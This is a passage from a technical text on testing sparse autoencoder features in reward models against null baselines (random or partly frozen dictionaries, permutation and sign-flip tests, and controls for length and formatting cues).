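Random directions reconstruct hidden states better than one might expect, and how well they do depends on the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. Suppose the dictionary has $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, and the encoder picks the $k$ directions with the largest dot products with the hidden state. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared cosines between the hidden state and those $k$ directions. The best reconstruction that scales all the dot products by one common factor explains a share of about

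$$\frac{S}{1+S}$$

of the variance. A random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/n$, but the encoder picks the most favorable ones. With 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions and 160 active, the chosen ones average about ten times $1/n$. Then $S \approx 160 \times 10/2304 \approx 0.69$, and the random dictionary explains about 41% of the variance. With half as many active features it explains 28%, and with a tenth as many directions 29%. A random dictionary that is smaller or sparser than the trained one is therefore too easy to beat.

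The directions in both dictionaries should have length 1. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activation doubles its reward alignment but leaves its reward contribution unchanged, so if lengths aren't fixed, a ranking by alignment will partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale.

Firing rates are harder to match. A researcher can give each random feature the activation threshold that makes it fire as often as one of the trained features, but then the number of active features varies between responses, whereas a TopK SAE keeps it fixed. The researcher can instead keep the TopK rule and compare trained features only with random features that fire about equally often.

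The researcher also has to choose how to draw the directions. The simplest method makes every direction equally likely. A stricter one draws them from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of the hidden states themselves, so that they favor the same directions as the hidden states. The cosine between such a feature and the reward head $w$ then has a variance of about $w^\top \Sigma\, w / (\|w\|^2 \operatorname{tr}\Sigma)$. This is the formula for a covariance-matched head with the roles of head and feature exchanged. If the head lies along a direction in which the hidden states vary a lot, many random features will have large alignments with it.

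Some random dictionaries have parts that are still trained, and those parts need the same data and number of training steps as the trained SAE.

### Freezing half of an SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues randomized an SAE's encoder and decoder separately and trained the rest of the SAE as usual.

Their *frozen decoder* keeps random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. Their *frozen encoder* keeps random activation patterns, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

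Most experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The researchers repeated the experiments on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens of web text, presented in the same order. Training each one took about 12 hours on one GPU.

They compared the versions on four measures. *Explained variance* is the share of the variance in the hidden states that the SAE reconstructs. For *automatic interpretability*, GPT-4o-mini described a feature from up to 15 passages that activated it strongly. A second copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half of the new passages did, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

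*Sparse probing* picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative product reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Chance accuracy is again 0.5. *Causal editing* transfers some feature activations from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit makes the language model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

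The table gives averages over three training runs of a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 160 active features. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features per batch.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
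| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE, including on automatic interpretability, where it scored 0.88 against 0.90. The frozen decoder does well on probing but falls clearly behind on the other two measures in the table. It also fell behind on reconstruction with JumpReLU, another type of SAE, scoring 0.58 against 0.85 for the trained version. In single runs with 160 or more active features, the frozen BatchTopK decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, and the trained SAE 0.72 to 0.74.

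The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline score is the best that any baseline achieved on that measure. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single random dictionary achieved all three.

In the table, the frozen decoder's directions have the same covariance as the hidden states. With evenly distributed directions instead, the decoder explained 43% of the variance in Gemma's middle layer and 40% in the later one. The calculation above gives 41% for Gemma, whether or not the hidden states have structure. For the sizes used on Llama it gives 30%, and the measured value was 27%. A random decoder therefore reconstructs hidden states about as well as geometry alone predicts, and the trained SAE does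 much better.

Some of the apparent ties are artifacts of the measures. An edit that does nothing would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others, so it should score about 0.5 on editing. On Llama, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. At that layer, and at the later layer of Gemma, the editing score barely distinguishes a working dictionary from a useless one. It does distinguish them at the middle layer of Gemma, where the trained SAE scores 0.22 above the do-nothing score and the frozen decoder scores 0.05 above it.

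In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the benchmark collection that supplied the probing and editing tests. Two other measures in the collection failed several checks, and the rest were noisier and separated SAEs less well than researchers had assumed. A random dictionary can therefore match a trained one on an insensitive measure even if the trained one is better. With three runs per version, Korznikov and colleagues still found the trained SAE significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

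### Whether a cosine of 0.8 counts as random

The near-tie with the soft-frozen decoder is evidence against trained SAEs only if that decoder is essentially random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it is. Suppose the network has a true feature in some direction unrelated to the random starting points. The probability that a given starting point has a cosine of 0.8 or more with it is at most

$$e^{-n\tau^2/2} = e^{-2304 \times 0.64/2} \approx 10^{-320},$$

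where $\tau$ is the required cosine. Even with 73,728 starting points, practically no true feature lies within reach of any of them. The good scores must then come from combining nearly random directions.

But a direction can be useful without reaching a true feature. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can rotate by 37°, which gives it a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ perpendicular to where it started. If it starts perpendicular to a true feature, it can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. In 2,304 dimensions, this is 29 standard deviations above the mean for random directions. A decoder can therefore learn a lot about the network while staying close to its starting point.

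The researchers' own tests with tighter limits support this reading. The table also includes the two extremes, a fixed decoder and one that can move freely. All directions were evenly distributed at the start.

| Required cosine with the start | Highest possible cosine with a perpendicular target | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
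| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting the directions move just 18° (a cosine of 0.95) closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance and 75% of the gap in editing. If random directions were sufficient, such a small movement wouldn't matter. Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and editing hardly change between cosines of 0.80 and 0.95. However, the largest change in editing comes between 0.95 and 1, and at 1 the decoder doesn't learn at all.

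The soft-frozen decoder is better evidence that passing the usual tests doesn't show an SAE has found the true directions. It passes them even though its directions are at most 0.6 aligned with typical true features, if such features exist. An experiment with artificial data shows this more directly. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

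The good result may not carry over to TopK SAEs, which reward model researchers often use, because on real activations the frozen versions of TopK were as competitive as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". They leave open how the near-random decoders achieve their scores. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and interpreting the gap on each measure separately.

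### Features that are random throughout

Each of these baselines uses a partly trained SAE. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used a completely untrained dictionary to predict from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial would be completed. Shen multiplied hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by a random matrix to get 65,536 features, then kept the 24 largest values for each token. The trained SAE used for comparison had the same number of features, total and active. Shen included the network's own 4,096 neurons as a third set of features.

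| | Trained SAE | Random dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical attributes that one feature detects well, out of 167 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Features whose name passes the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Features whose name passes the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |

The attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, come from expert annotations of the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials. One language model named each feature, and another, given only the name, tried to pick out the passages that activated the feature. The standard test used the passages that activated the feature most strongly, and the harder test added passages that activated it weakly. The trained SAE had 2.3 times as many successes as the random dictionary on the standard test and about six times as many on the harder one. The passages that activate a random feature most strongly can share a topic by chance, but the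 weakly activating passages are less likely to share it too.

This agrees with the results for Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder, whose activation patterns were also random. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automatic interpretability. The versions with high scores had encoders that could learn when each feature should be active. One feature from these experiments was described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would fit easily into a list of what a reward model scores highly.

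The same gap didn't appear in prediction accuracy. On trial completion, a classifier using the SAE's features was only "at least as accurate" as one using the random dictionary. A random dictionary can preserve the information needed for a prediction while spreading it over features that nobody can name, and the same may happen in a reward model.

### A reward model with a random encoder

The reward model closest to such a comparison is SARM, the design in which Zhang and colleagues feed SAE activations directly into the reward head. They trained a TopK SAE on an intermediate layer of a Llama model, using about 50 million text sequences. The SAE saw only the last token of each sentence, because its hidden state tends to summarize what came before. The score is a weighted sum of the SAE's activations:

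$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight in the head. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama keeps 16 of the 32 layers and has 65,536 features, with 192 active. The model doesn't use the SAE's decoder, so $w_i$ takes the place of the reward alignment. During training on preference pairs, the encoder stayed fixed while the head and the layers below the SAE continued to learn.

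GPT-4o described the features after training, using passages that activated them. The signs of the weights fit the descriptions. Features for calculations and programming (+0.00080) and ethical considerations (+0.00071) have positive weights, while features for offensive language (−0.00083) and harmful advice (−0.00088) have negative weights.

It is hard to tell whether these weights are small or large without a reference level. Training for three passes over about 80,000 pairs, in batches of 512, takes about 470 steps. Zhang and colleagues trained the SAE with Adam, an optimizer that usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If they used it here too, with their learning rate of 0.000004, no weight could move much further than 0.0019. If the head also starts at zero, as it does in a checkpoint they released, a weight of 0.0008 means that training pushed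 it in the same direction fairly consistently, but not that the feature has an unusually large effect on the score. Publishing all 65,536 weights, along with those of a head trained on scrambled labels, would show how unusual the examples are.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant. They selected the feature with the formula from *SAFER*, which ranks features by how much more active they are on chosen responses than on rejected ones. On the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2, the scores of good responses to safety-related prompts rose, while the scores of all other responses, including bad responses to the same prompts, hardly changed.

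This shows that the feature's activations generalize to a second dataset. It is weaker evidence about why the original model gave its scores. Multiplying the weight by $c$ changes the score by exactly $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, so the result follows from where the feature is active. A random feature with the same activations would have produced the same shift. The missing comparison is to apply the selection formula to 65,536 random features, change the weight of the one it selects, and test whether this also separates good safety responses from the rest.

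Their ablation does involve random weights. They replaced the pretrained encoder with "a randomly initialized linear layer" with the same number of parameters.

| RewardBench 2 | Pretrained encoder | Random start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 65.7 | 2.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 42.5 | 38.4 | 4.1 |
| Math | 63.9 | 64.5 | −0.6 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 88.9 | 2.4 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 88.2 | 7.8 |
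| Ties | 79.6 | 64.9 | 14.7 |
| Overall | 73.6 | 68.4 | 5.2 |

Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the random layer stayed fixed or was trained on the preference pairs, or whether it kept the limit of 192 active features. If it stayed fixed and sparse, it is a true random dictionary. If it was trained, the ablation compares two starting points for training. Without the limit on active features, the ablation would also compare a sparse layer with a dense one. They conclude that the model benefits from the SAE's interpretable features, but a better starting point could explain the result just as well. Nearly half of the overall gap comes from one category, Ties, whose questions have several equally good answers.

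Even a properly controlled gap in accuracy wouldn't test the attributions. The layers below the encoder can learn to produce hidden states that suit random features, and a head with 65,536 weights can then combine those features into a good score. The random version scores 68.4, higher than ArmoRM (66.5) and another reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama (67.7). Accuracy also can't distinguish $f_c, f_r$ from $g_1, g_2$, which give identical scores but different attributions. To test the attributions, Zhang and colleagues would have to describe the random features too, check the descriptions on new passages, and count how often the sign of each feature's weight fits its description.

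### Agreement between training runs

If a feature belongs to the reward model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find it again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should always report how well the features from such runs agree. In the 2025 version, they showed that agreement can be high with suitable choices, such as a TopK SAE.

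A common measure of agreement between two dictionaries finds each feature's highest cosine with any feature in the other dictionary, then averages these cosines. Two random dictionaries with 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.07, roughly the same as the largest cosine between that many features and a random head. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives this null from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines, with a formula that matched simulated values to within 0.03%. The random score is much higher in small networks. In a transformer with 128 dimensions, two SAEs eventually reached an agreement of 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random level. So the random level was about 0.30, a score that would be impressive in an 8-billion-parameter model.

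Liu also found that reconstruction reached its final quality by epoch 20, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same problem for SAEs trained with little compute, where reconstruction seemed to have converged but agreement between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training improved agreement between the directions, although agreement in activations and in effects on the network lagged behind. A reward model researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off could therefore publish a list of features that a second run wouldn't reproduce. High agreement can also mislead, as when Liu reset inactive features during training and agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level seen without resets.

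The random dictionaries must go through the same matching procedure as the trained ones. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks that solve physics equations, pairs the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their total cosine similarity, then does the same for two random dictionaries of equal size. One-to-one matching gives lower scores than letting several features share the same best match, so a null that allowed sharing would be too strict.

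Features can differ between runs without the dictionary being arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that features which reappear in other runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. But groups of these unstable features often covered the same few dimensions in every run, with each SAE dividing those dimensions up differently. If a reward depends on such a group, crediting the group may be justified even though crediting any one of its features isn't.

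A matching direction also doesn't guarantee a matching effect, since the two features may be active in different places. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two networks that process images. Li removed a feature, measured the change $\delta$ in the network's output, then removed the feature's match from another SAE and measured the change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

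$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

with the sums running over all test images. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 pairs passed. In the first of these, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder still failed.

Li compared these shares with three nulls. The first gave the second SAE a frozen random decoder, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. The second null used SAEs trained on artificial data with the same covariance as the real activations. Li ran it in two settings, where one of 5,120 pairs passed. The third null kept the trained SAEs but permuted the matches, so that each feature received another feature's match. None of these 4,608 pairs passed.

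The random decoders weren't matched for sparsity. In one setting they had 929 active features per token, against 223 for the trained SAEs, so sparsity may account for part of the difference in results. Permuting the matches avoids this problem because every feature comes from a trained SAE. However, it only shows that two unrelated features rarely have the same effect, and as Li notes, it doesn't isolate the effect of learning the decoder.

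Permuted matches would be a harder test for a reward model than for Li's networks. Li's networks return hundreds of vectors per image, and two unrelated features will hardly ever change all of them in the same way. A reward model returns one number per response, so two unrelated features could easily produce similar changes across a test set if both raise the score and are more active on long responses. The share of permuted pairs that pass could then be well above zero, and the matched pairs would have to pass at a higher rate.

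### Recomputing the reward attribution

A complete test replaces the trained dictionary with a random one, keeps the reward head $w$, and recomputes every contribution $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ on the same held-out preference pairs. For a claim that the head favors certain features, the right null is an SAE with a frozen random decoder, because every alignment $w \cdot d_i$ is then fixed before training begins. A frozen random encoder is better for a claim that depends on the features' descriptions, since it fixes when each feature is active.

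Random dictionaries can do very well on an obvious test statistic, the share of the reward variance that the dictionary explains. For example, a fully random dictionary could have SARM's sizes, 65,536 features with 192 active, and sit directly before the head of a conventional reward model with 4,096 dimensions. By the earlier formula, it would explain about 31% of the variance in the hidden states. How well it explains the reward depends on how much the hidden states vary along $w$. The table gives the squared correlation between the true scores and the scores of the reconstructions. It also gives the sum of the ten largest positive contributions, as a share of a score one standard deviation above the mean.

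| Variance along the head, relative to an average direction | Reward variance explained | Share of the ten largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 31% | 70% |
| 10 times | 82% | 23% |
| 100 times | 98% | 8% |

The reconstruction error of a random dictionary is spread over all 4,096 dimensions, so very little of it lies along the reward head $w$. If the scores vary much more than the error along the head, the reconstruction preserves them almost perfectly. A trained dictionary that explains 80% of the reward variance may therefore be no better than a random one. The researcher can find the relevant row by computing $n\, w^\top \Sigma\, w/(\|w\|^2 \operatorname{tr}\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the stored hidden states.

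The ten largest contributions show the opposite pattern. In the first row, ten meaningless features seem to account for 70% of a score, because the 192 contributions are large compared with their sum and mostly cancel. In the other rows, the random dictionary spreads the reward over many small contributions, so a trained dictionary whose top ten accounted for 60% of the scores would clearly stand out there. Dictionaries drawn with the covariance of the hidden states would be a stricter comparison, because they also contain features along the dominant directions.

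A trained SAE also reconstructs more of the hidden state than a random one with the same number of active features. If the researcher divides the contributions of the top ten features by the true score gap, the trained dictionary may score higher only because it leaves less of the gap unexplained. Dividing by each dictionary's own reconstructed gap removes this advantage, though the ratio becomes unstable when that gap is small. If the trained dictionary scores higher on both measures, better reconstruction is unlikely to explain the difference.

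The computing time depends on how much of the null dictionary must be trained. A fully random dictionary needs no training, so a researcher can draw a thousand of them for stored hidden states. A dictionary with a frozen encoder or decoder takes about as long to train as an ordinary SAE. Eldagla and colleagues needed 15 minutes for 16,384 features, and at that rate a hundred such dictionaries would take about 25 hours on one GPU. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per SAE, and at that rate a hundred would take 50 days.

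## Shuffling activations and labels, and checking for surface cues

A shuffle null keeps the model, reward head and dictionary fixed and breaks only the link between a feature and the preferences. It suits claims like Zhang and colleagues' classification of SARM's features as positive or negative, which is based on the sign of the correlation between a feature's activation and human preferences. The researcher needs only stored activations and labels, so thousands of shuffles take very little compute.

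The hard part of shuffling is deciding what to exchange. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) states that rearranging the data must not change their joint probability distribution if the null hypothesis is true. Two responses to the same prompt meet this condition if a coin flip decided which one counts as chosen, but a response to a coding question and a response to a request for a poem usually don't.

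### Swapping chosen and rejected

For each preference pair, a sign-flip test computes the feature's activation on the chosen response minus its activation on the rejected one. If the raters' choices are unrelated to the feature, the opposite labels would have been equally likely, and swapping the labels reverses the sign of the difference. The test repeatedly gives every difference a random sign, adds them up, and counts how often the sum is at least as large as the sum of the original differences.

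Suppose there are ten pairs with differences of size 1, nine of them positive and one negative. The sum is 8. Ten pairs have $2^{10} = 1024$ possible sign patterns, and the sum reaches 8 in the ten patterns with exactly one minus sign and in the one with none:

$$p = \frac{10 + 1}{1024} \approx 0.011.$$

This is fairly strong evidence for a single feature chosen in advance. But in a dictionary of 65,536 features, all with similar data and none related to preference, about 700 would reach the same level by chance, and 64 of those would be positive in all ten pairs.

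One remedy is to record the largest value across all features in each shuffle and compare the real maximum with those values. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this kind of null for the difference in average activation between two groups. It reports that dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation made the result look larger with random labels than with real ones, because reconstruction noise dominated the standard deviation in the shuffled data.

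Real features are also sparse. On most pairs, a feature is inactive on both responses, so the difference is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing. If a feature differs in only four of the ten pairs, there are 16 distinct sign patterns, so its p-value can't fall below 1/16 even if all four differences are positive. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of pairs where the feature differs, however large the dataset is.

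A sign-flip test assumes that positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely under the null. Random labels guarantee this symmetry, but other uses of the test need a separate argument for it. *Reward Auditor* (2025) perturbs preference pairs, measures how much each score gap changes, and flips the signs of the changes to test the null hypothesis that the perturbation causes no degradation on average. The changes can average zero without being symmetric if a perturbation raises most gaps slightly and lowers a few a lot. *Reward Auditor* divides the average change by its standard error, which makes the p-values approximately right for large samples even without symmetry.

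### Pairs that share a prompt

Four ranked responses to one prompt give six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. If the best response happens to cite a source and the others don't, the citation feature gets three positive differences from a single response. Flipping the three signs separately would treat them as independent evidence.

In the example above, suppose the ten pairs came from five prompts with two pairs each. Four prompts supplied two positive differences each, and the fifth supplied one positive and one negative. If both pairs from a prompt flip together, there are only $2^5 = 32$ sign patterns. The sum reaches 8 in two of them, because the first four prompts must keep their signs and the fifth adds zero either way. The p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, almost six times as high as before.

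*Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) gives the formal rule that all observations in a dependent block must receive the same sign. The block can be larger than a prompt. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, a neuroscience paper, flips a participant's whole curve at once to preserve its structure over time. Preference data may need the same treatment for raters, because Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found stable differences among 1,396 PRISM participants in how much weight they gave to several concrete features, especially length. If a claim is about raters in general, a researcher should flip all of one rater's pairs together.

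If raters ranked or scored every response, permuting the scores among the responses to each prompt is better than flipping pairs. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways. Flipping their six pairs separately gives 64 patterns, but no ranking could produce 40 of them because they contain cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Flipping all six together is valid but allows only two patterns. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) permutes rankings in a similar way to study the preferences of language models. For each domain, it shuffles the list of entities 25,000 times and decides every pairwise comparison by the shuffled order, which keeps the comparisons consistent with each other.

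### Why free shuffling finds too much

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't fix the average score for each prompt. A reward model might give all answers to coding questions higher scores than all poems. A feature for program code would correlate strongly with the score and exceed a baseline that shuffles scores across all responses, even if it didn't distinguish good answers to coding questions from bad ones. Shuffling scores only within each prompt controls for this correlation.

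Free shuffling also fails when prompts differ only by chance. Suppose 80% of the variance in scores lies between prompts, each prompt has four responses, and a feature is equally active on all four. The true variance of the correlation is $1 + 3 \times 0.8 = 3.4$ times what the shuffle implies, so a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 29%.

Brain imaging studies that include relatives have the same problem. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, looked for associations between body size and the thickness or area of the cortex in about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. When they permuted people freely, four small regions seemed significant even after correction for testing the whole brain. None remained significant when they restricted the permutations to preserve family structure. In their simulations, free permutation was invalid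 only when relatives resembled each other on both variables. Feature activations and reward scores usually both depend on the prompt, so reward model researchers should expect free permutation to be invalid. Restricting the permutations reduced power slightly when the simulated observations were independent.

Tokens within a response aren't exchangeable either. A researcher can run the reward model on successively longer prefixes of a response and look for features whose activations rise and fall with the score. Both the activations and the score may change slowly, which causes the same false positives as smooth brain maps. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action, when slightly under 10% should have passed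 by chance. The analysis used a t-test, but shuffling individual trials also assumes that trials are independent.

One of their remedies compares a neuron's activity with action values from other sessions, which drift just as slowly. They detected no action-value neurons when they applied a corrected analysis to recordings in which researchers had identified such neurons. For a reward model, the researcher could compare a feature's activations on one response with the running score of another response of similar length. Unlike the circular shift, this also works for short responses.

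### Shuffling within bands of length or format

Shuffling within prompts doesn't control for length, because responses to the same prompt can differ greatly in length. A *local permutation test* exchanges activations only among responses with similar values of a confounder such as length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the test for a categorical confounder as using only permutations that keep every observation's category the same. The null hypothesis is then the narrower one that the feature is unrelated to preference among responses of equal length.

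For preference pairs, the shuffle needs to use the feature's activation on the longer response minus its activation on the shorter one. It permutes these differences within groups of pairs that have similar length gaps, using one pair per prompt. Every shuffle then preserves a feature's tendency to be more active on longer responses, which flipping the signs of the differences at random would destroy.

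Wide bands leave some confounding. Suppose a feature and the score each have a correlation of 0.7 with length and no other connection, and the lengths are evenly spread. With four equal bands, 1/16 of the variance in length remains within the bands, and the feature and the score still have a correlation of 0.057 within them. With 10,000 responses, this is 5.7 standard deviations from zero, so a feature that tracks only length passes the test easily. Twenty bands reduce the correlation to 0.0024, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

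Narrow bands contain fewer responses to swap. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves an upper limit on the power of any valid test when observations rarely share a value of the confounder. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), which studies bands chosen from the data, finds that in a model with linear confounding, bands with equal numbers of observations work best, and power increases by less and less as the bands grow. Narrow bands may therefore reduce power less than feared.

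Shuffling within bands becomes impractical with several cues. Four cues with five levels each make 625 cells, so 2,000 responses average about three per cell. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the bands with shuffles that have unequal probabilities, so that long, heavily formatted responses are more likely to receive activations typical of such responses. This requires estimating how the feature depends on the cues, and errors in that estimate can produce false positives.

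The Freedman–Lane procedure, one of the two best methods in the comparison by Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, uses regression instead. The researcher predicts the scores from the cues, shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the predictions, and refits the regression with the feature included. The procedure controls for the cues only as well as the regression describes their effect. If the score rises with length up to 300 words and then levels off, a straight line misses part of the length effect, which may then be attributed to the feature.

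### Beating the shuffle with length alone

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a range of 56% to 63% for how often the longer response is the chosen one in open preference datasets. If the rate is 60%, a feature that simply counts words would be higher on the chosen response in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Random sign flips give 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8, so the feature would exceed the null mean by 6.3 standard deviations. The test would correctly show that the feature tracks preference, but a description such as "thorough explanation" would still be misleading.

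This can happen even when length doesn't dominate the scores. *PIKA* (2025), which scored five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts, concludes that length was not the main influence on its reward model. The longest candidate won for 30.8% of the prompts, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. But the longest candidate would win 20% of the time by chance, and 30.8% is 19 standard deviations above that.

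Style can outweigh correctness. RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, pairs correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on unmodified preference data and tested it on all combinations of these styles. It scored the correct response higher in 87.6% of pairs when that response had the richer style, in 70.6% when the styles matched, and in 42.4% when the incorrect response had the richer style. The pairs with matching styles are well suited to a sign-flip test, because a feature for Markdown differs little between their two responses.

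In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted preferences from text features without using a reward model. They trained small SAEs, with 32 features and about four active per pair, on the difference between the text embeddings of two responses. These features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. In a dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. A reward model feature that predicts preferences may therefore reflect a property of the text that an ordinary embedding also captures.

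Their regression for each feature includes the difference in word count. Without this control, features resembling length appear among the preferences. The control does not remove the effect of layout. On LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points when length was held constant.

### What reward-selected features separated

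The clusters that Nagilla and colleagues found among high- and low-reward solutions show that a convincing separation can come largely from surface cues. A language model wrote the solutions during reinforcement learning, with rewards between −1 and 3. Nagilla and colleagues labeled 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good and 1,000 with at most 0.5 as bad. Their SAE had 16,384 features for layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

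They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and 0 means the groups overlap. On all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually separated the groups with a silhouette above 0.1 and projected these onto a two-dimensional map, where the score was 0.79. They acknowledge that selection produced this jump, because they picked features for separating the groups and then measured separation on the same examples.

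The comparison SAE, trained on ordinary text, scored 0.012 on all features. Its best single feature reached 0.059, and its 50 most different features gave only 0.02 after projection.

Nagilla and colleagues then tried to tell good solutions from bad ones without using a language model's activations at all:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
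| The same, without digits or words that mark the answer | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

The text classifier scored 0.75 on held-out solutions. Of the good solutions, 99% put the final answer in a box and all closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects whether a solution is complete.

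The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the words alone are enough to separate the groups. It does not show that completeness explains most of the difference. Removing the words that mark an answer hardly lowered the text classifier's AUC, so the classifier had other information to use, perhaps the topic or the vocabulary of the reasoning. The result for the three structural cues is also very uncertain.

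The paper lists further limits: the evaluation sets are small, each result comes from a single run, and the labels measure reward instead of reasoning quality. Training was also very short, with 500 steps of 16 examples each.

The text classifier was the informative comparison. A label shuffle would probably not have exposed the problem, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with surface cues.

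### Rewriting a response twice

A researcher can edit one response and see how the reward model's score changes, instead of comparing different responses. The researcher can ask a language model to make the response longer or more positive and change nothing else. But language models also fix typos and tidy up formatting without being asked, and those changes may also affect the score.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Let $R$ be the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ a rewrite of response $y$ without the attribute. For a response that has the attribute, they compute

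$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where the second rewrite puts the attribute back. A response that lacks the attribute goes through the same steps in the opposite order. Both texts in the comparison have then been through the rewriting model, so its habits should cancel out.

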